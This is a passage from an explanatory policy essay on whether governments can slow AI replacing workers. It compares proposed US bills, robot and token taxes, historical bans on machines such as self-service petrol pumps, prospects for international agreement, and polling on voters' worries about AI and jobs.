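The 3% tax on AI would do little to discourage firms from replacing workers. The Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026) says the tax would help cancel out the tax break for automating a job. In the earlier invoice example, the firm pays $50,000 a year for AI, so the tax would add at most $1,500. Replacing the eight clerks saves the firm about $37,000 in payroll tax, roughly 25 times as much. The AI tax would have to reach 73% to cancel that saving,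 and more than 570% to make keeping the clerks cheaper.

Senator Mark Kelly's Make AI Work for Americans Act, introduced in September, would tax digital advertising revenue at 5%, AI companies' excess profits at 50%, and AI usage. Only the usage tax would add to the cost of using AI in place of a worker. Roll Call's *Tech taxes would drive Kelly's labor-focused 'AI Horizon Fund'* (2026) reports that the fund would start with $30 billion of public money, to be repaid later. The bill would also raise unemployment benefits to at least 75% of previous pay for 26 weeks, or about $22,500 in total for a clerk earning $60,000 a year.

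Senator Ron Wyden's Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act, introduced on 23 October, deals almost entirely with what happens after people lose their jobs. It would require every state to offer at least 26 weeks of unemployment benefits. If unemployment reached 8.5%, people could receive benefits for 52 weeks, according to CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net*. Unemployment is now 4%, so in a labour force of about 170 million, more than 7 million additional people would have to be out of work before the 52-week extension applied.

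Wyden's bill might even make layoffs slightly cheaper for employers relative to the benefits laid-off workers receive. American employers who lay off many people usually pay higher state unemployment tax, but the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026) would have the federal government pay for all extended benefits, so employers would not pay for those extra weeks. The bill also includes a jobseeker allowance, which could help graduates shut out by a hiring freeze, since ordinary benefits generally require previous work.

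Senators Mark Warner, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, want large companies and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs to the Department of Labor, which would publish the data. Reporting would not change the cost of replacing workers, and it would rely on employers' own explanations for the layoffs. It could still make companies more careful if customers or voters object to the reported layoffs.

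| Proposal | Effect on the decision to replace people | Help for people replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Casar | Slightly dearer AI, more so as unemployment rises | Public jobs |
| Kelly | Dearer AI through the usage tax | Higher benefits and retraining |
| Wyden | None intended | Longer benefits and paid retraining |
| Warner and Hawley | Publicity only | None |
| Gottheimer and Lawler | Cheaper training for current staff | None |

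The last row shows a bipartisan House proposal for a tax credit worth 30% of what an employer spends on AI training, up to $2,500 a year per employee. In the invoice example, training the ten clerks costs $30,000, so the credit would be $9,000. That would lead an employer to choose assistance only if the two choices were already almost equally profitable.

None of these bills has become law. The Warner and Hawley bill has stalled since 2025 because most Republicans follow Donald Trump's hands-off approach to AI, according to World Journal's *擔心AI讓大批勞工丟工作 民主黨參議員提案擴大失業保險*, which relays The New York Times. Kelly's bill had no co-sponsors when he introduced it. All of them lapse when the present Congress ends in early January 2027.

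The midterm elections in November improved their chances. Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). But most legislation needs 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a presidential veto takes two thirds of the votes in each chamber. If every member voted, Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and as many as 31 Republican representatives to override a veto by Trump, who stays in office until January 2029.

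National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* reports that Democratic leaders on the tax committees want to tax AI and data centres and to undo the immediate deduction for equipment. Undoing it would remove part of the tax advantage that machines now have over workers. The Legal 500's *Post-Election Tax Outlook* (2026) lists tax measures that might pass in the weeks before the new Congress meets. They include measures on film credits, digital assets and motorsports, but no tax on AI.

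### Taxing robots and tokens

Economists were studying taxes on automation well before these bills. They usually start from the principle that a government should tax incomes or purchases and leave firms free to choose the cheapest way to produce, because distorting that choice reduces the economy's total output. Supporters of a robot tax therefore need a reason to depart from this principle.

*Should Robots Be Taxed?*, by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, finds a reason to tax robots while some workers are too old to change occupation. Robots lower the pay of people who do routine work, and the government can't fully compensate them through income tax because it observes what people earn but not which kind of worker they are. Taxing robots raises routine wages directly. In the model, the tax is worthwhile only until the current generation of routine workers retires. After that, the best rate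 is zero because younger people can choose other occupations. That conclusion would be weaker if AI could also do the work in those occupations.

Costinot and Werning's *Robots, Trade, and Luddism* calculates the best tax on robots from estimates of how much they affect wages at different levels of pay. For the United States, the best rate is roughly 1% to 4% of a robot's price, and it can fall as automation spreads. The tax is meant to share the gains from automation, and at such rates few employers would change their plans. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas reach a much higher tax because their model includes the sales other firms lose when workers are laid off.

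A token tax is the version aimed at AI software. Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks*, propose adding a percentage to the customer's bill, collected by the country where the customer uses the model. Countries without AI companies would then collect revenue too, and a laboratory could not avoid the tax by running its model in a low-tax country. The tax would apply only to final consumption, not to AI that one business sells to another. This exemption protects investment, but a firm that replaced its invoice clerks with AI would pay no tax for doing so. The tax would therefore raise money from AI without making employers any less likely to use it in place of people.

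Any such tax has to define what it covers. Casar argues in The American Prospect that AI companies already count tokens to bill customers. Irwin and colleagues worry that companies could report fewer tokens than they process, since software can split the same text into different numbers of tokens and some models produce reasoning that customers never see. They suggest that cloud companies keep independent counts, and that tax offices use an average rate for each type of model when the counts look wrong, much as Norway taxes oil at an official price. They accept that neither method is reliable yet. Ordinary invoices would help, because a customer who deducts the cost of AI has a reason to declare the full price.

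An employer that runs a free model on its own computers pays no supplier for it. Casar's bill would tax such a company if it used the model to reduce workforce costs. To collect the tax, officials would have to show why the company had installed the software, and the same program may assist some staff while replacing others. For models sold as a service, the bill doesn't distinguish between assisting staff and replacing them.

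Another difficulty is that falling prices shrink the tax. If the price of AI fell by 97%, as it has since the end of 2024, the invoice firm's bill would drop from $50,000 to $1,500 and a 3% tax on it would raise $45, though the same eight clerks would be out of work. Tom Steyer, a candidate for governor of California, proposed a fixed charge of a fraction of a cent for every unit of data instead, according to Common Dreams' *California Gov. Hopeful Steyer Proposes Fund to Guarantee Jobs for Workers*. A fixed charge doesn't shrink when the price falls, though a laboratory can reduce the total by making its models use fewer tokens.

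Xavier Oberson, a tax lawyer at the University of Geneva, would tax a robot on an estimate of the salary its owner saves by not employing a person, as Transformer explains. This is hard to apply to a new company that never employed any clerks, because someone has to decide how many it would have needed. RAND's *Tax Policy Options to Promote Employment* (2026) favours taxing outcomes, such as profit per worker, whatever technology a company uses, which avoids this problem. Such a tax would also penalise a law firm or an oil company with few staff and high profits.

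### Machines that governments have kept out

Governments can also forbid a machine. Some such bans have lasted longer than a working life.

| Place | What the government kept out | How long |
|---|---|---|
| England | Gig mills, which raised the surface of woollen cloth | 1551 to 1809, with weak enforcement near the end |
| New Jersey | Self-service petrol pumps | Since 1949 |
| Oregon | Self-service petrol pumps | 1951 to 2023, with exceptions in later years |
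| India | Driverless cars | Refused by the roads minister in 2017 and again in 2023 |
| California | Driverless heavy trucks | From 2014 until at least 2025, when officials proposed admitting them |

Legislators justified the petrol rules mainly by the danger of fire, although the rules also kept attendants in work. India's roads minister, Nitin Gadkari, by contrast, said he opposed driverless cars because they would take drivers' jobs. His refusal was a policy statement, so a successor could reverse it without changing a law.

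Parts of the same government can disagree about limiting automation. California's legislature voted in 2023 and 2024 to require a trained person in heavy driverless trucks, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill both times. Cities often have less say. In August 2023, state regulators let driverless taxis expand in San Francisco over the city's objections. New York has been more cautious, and still required a specialist behind the wheel when Waymo received its first permit to test in New York City in August 2025.

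Nearly all of these bans cover work that has to be done locally. Drivers in New Jersey can't refuel far from where they are, so the state's petrol stations lose little business to places without attendants. English mill owners did compete with cloth producers elsewhere, and they increasingly ignored the ban. Oregon's rule lasted 72 years, which is strong evidence that a state can resist a labour-saving machine for several generations when the saving is small and customers can't easily go elsewhere. It is weaker evidence about invoice processing, because a firm can send invoices abroad in seconds.

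### Whether states could agree

In the invoice example, AI cuts the cost of processing from $620,000 to $370,000. If a country left an agreement to limit automation, its firms could therefore offer foreign companies the same service for 40% less than firms in countries that kept to it. Members could tax the imported service, but this would be difficult because it arrives as data and doesn't pass through customs. An agreement would need to cover most countries with good internet connections, far more than the handful that can build nuclear weapons.

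Inspectors would also struggle to decide what to count. Arms inspectors can count missiles and silos, and AI inspectors could count chips, but the same chips run software that helps a clerk and software that replaces one. To tell the difference, inspectors would have to compare payrolls in employers' accounts over time, and a shrinking payroll might reflect falling sales.

On the other hand, a state would lose much less from being deceived about automation than about weapons. A hidden missile can destroy a city before anybody responds, while hidden automation takes customers away over several years, and other countries can impose tariffs when they notice. A rival's automation also gives foreign buyers cheaper goods. States therefore need less trust to agree to limit automation than to disarm, but they also have less reason to do so, because a rival's automation doesn't threaten their survival.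 Military uses of AI are an exception.

The closest precedent is in tax. Oberson compares an AI tax with the slow international effort to tax multinational companies, and thinks an AI tax could take as long. In 2021, after about eight years of wider talks on tax avoidance, more than 130 countries agreed on a minimum corporate tax rate of 15%. The agreement gives countries less reason to leave, because if one taxes a company below that rate, others can collect the difference. But in 2025 the G7 countries agreed to exempt American companies from the main parts of the scheme, after pressure from the United States.

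The United States threatened tariffs against European countries that taxed digital services, many of which American companies provide. Because the United States and China contain most of the AI supply chain, Irwin and colleagues expect them to use similar pressure against token taxes. They propose that a group of willing countries act together, and point out that the European Union passed its data protection law and its AI Act despite American opposition. A group the size of the European Union could tax AI used by its own residents, but it would have more difficulty protecting its exporters from competitors who paid no such tax.

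### Public opinion

Elected governments also have to consider voters, and American voters are uneasy about AI. In an October 2026 poll reported by CBS News, nearly 80% gave high importance to protecting workers as AI spreads. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a midterm exit poll in which 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of American adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, according to Common Dreams' *'As Toxic as AIPAC'*.

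These figures show broad support for doing something, but less agreement about what to do. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, which people may dislike for their noise or their effect on electricity bills. Fewer people fear for their own jobs than for jobs in general. In a June poll for Working Families Power, a campaign group, 73% of working-class voters worried that AI would lead to job losses, but in Gallup's August survey only 27% of respondents worried that technology could soon make their own job obsolete.

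Voters have acted most directly against data centres, passing more than 40 local and state measures to restrict them in November. If enough places did this, computing would become scarcer and AI more expensive for every use, whether it assisted people or replaced them. But a company can usually build in another county, and the industry has money to spend on politics. Leading the Future, a campaign fund that favours light regulation, started 2026 with $70 million.

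Chinese citizens can't vote their government out, and Shujing He, an analyst at the research firm Plenum, told the Associated Press that she sees far less hostility to AI in China than elsewhere. But the government worries about how people would react to mass layoffs. A manager at a large Chinese financial technology company told Reuters that private firms would have to tolerate some inefficiency to avoid such layoffs.
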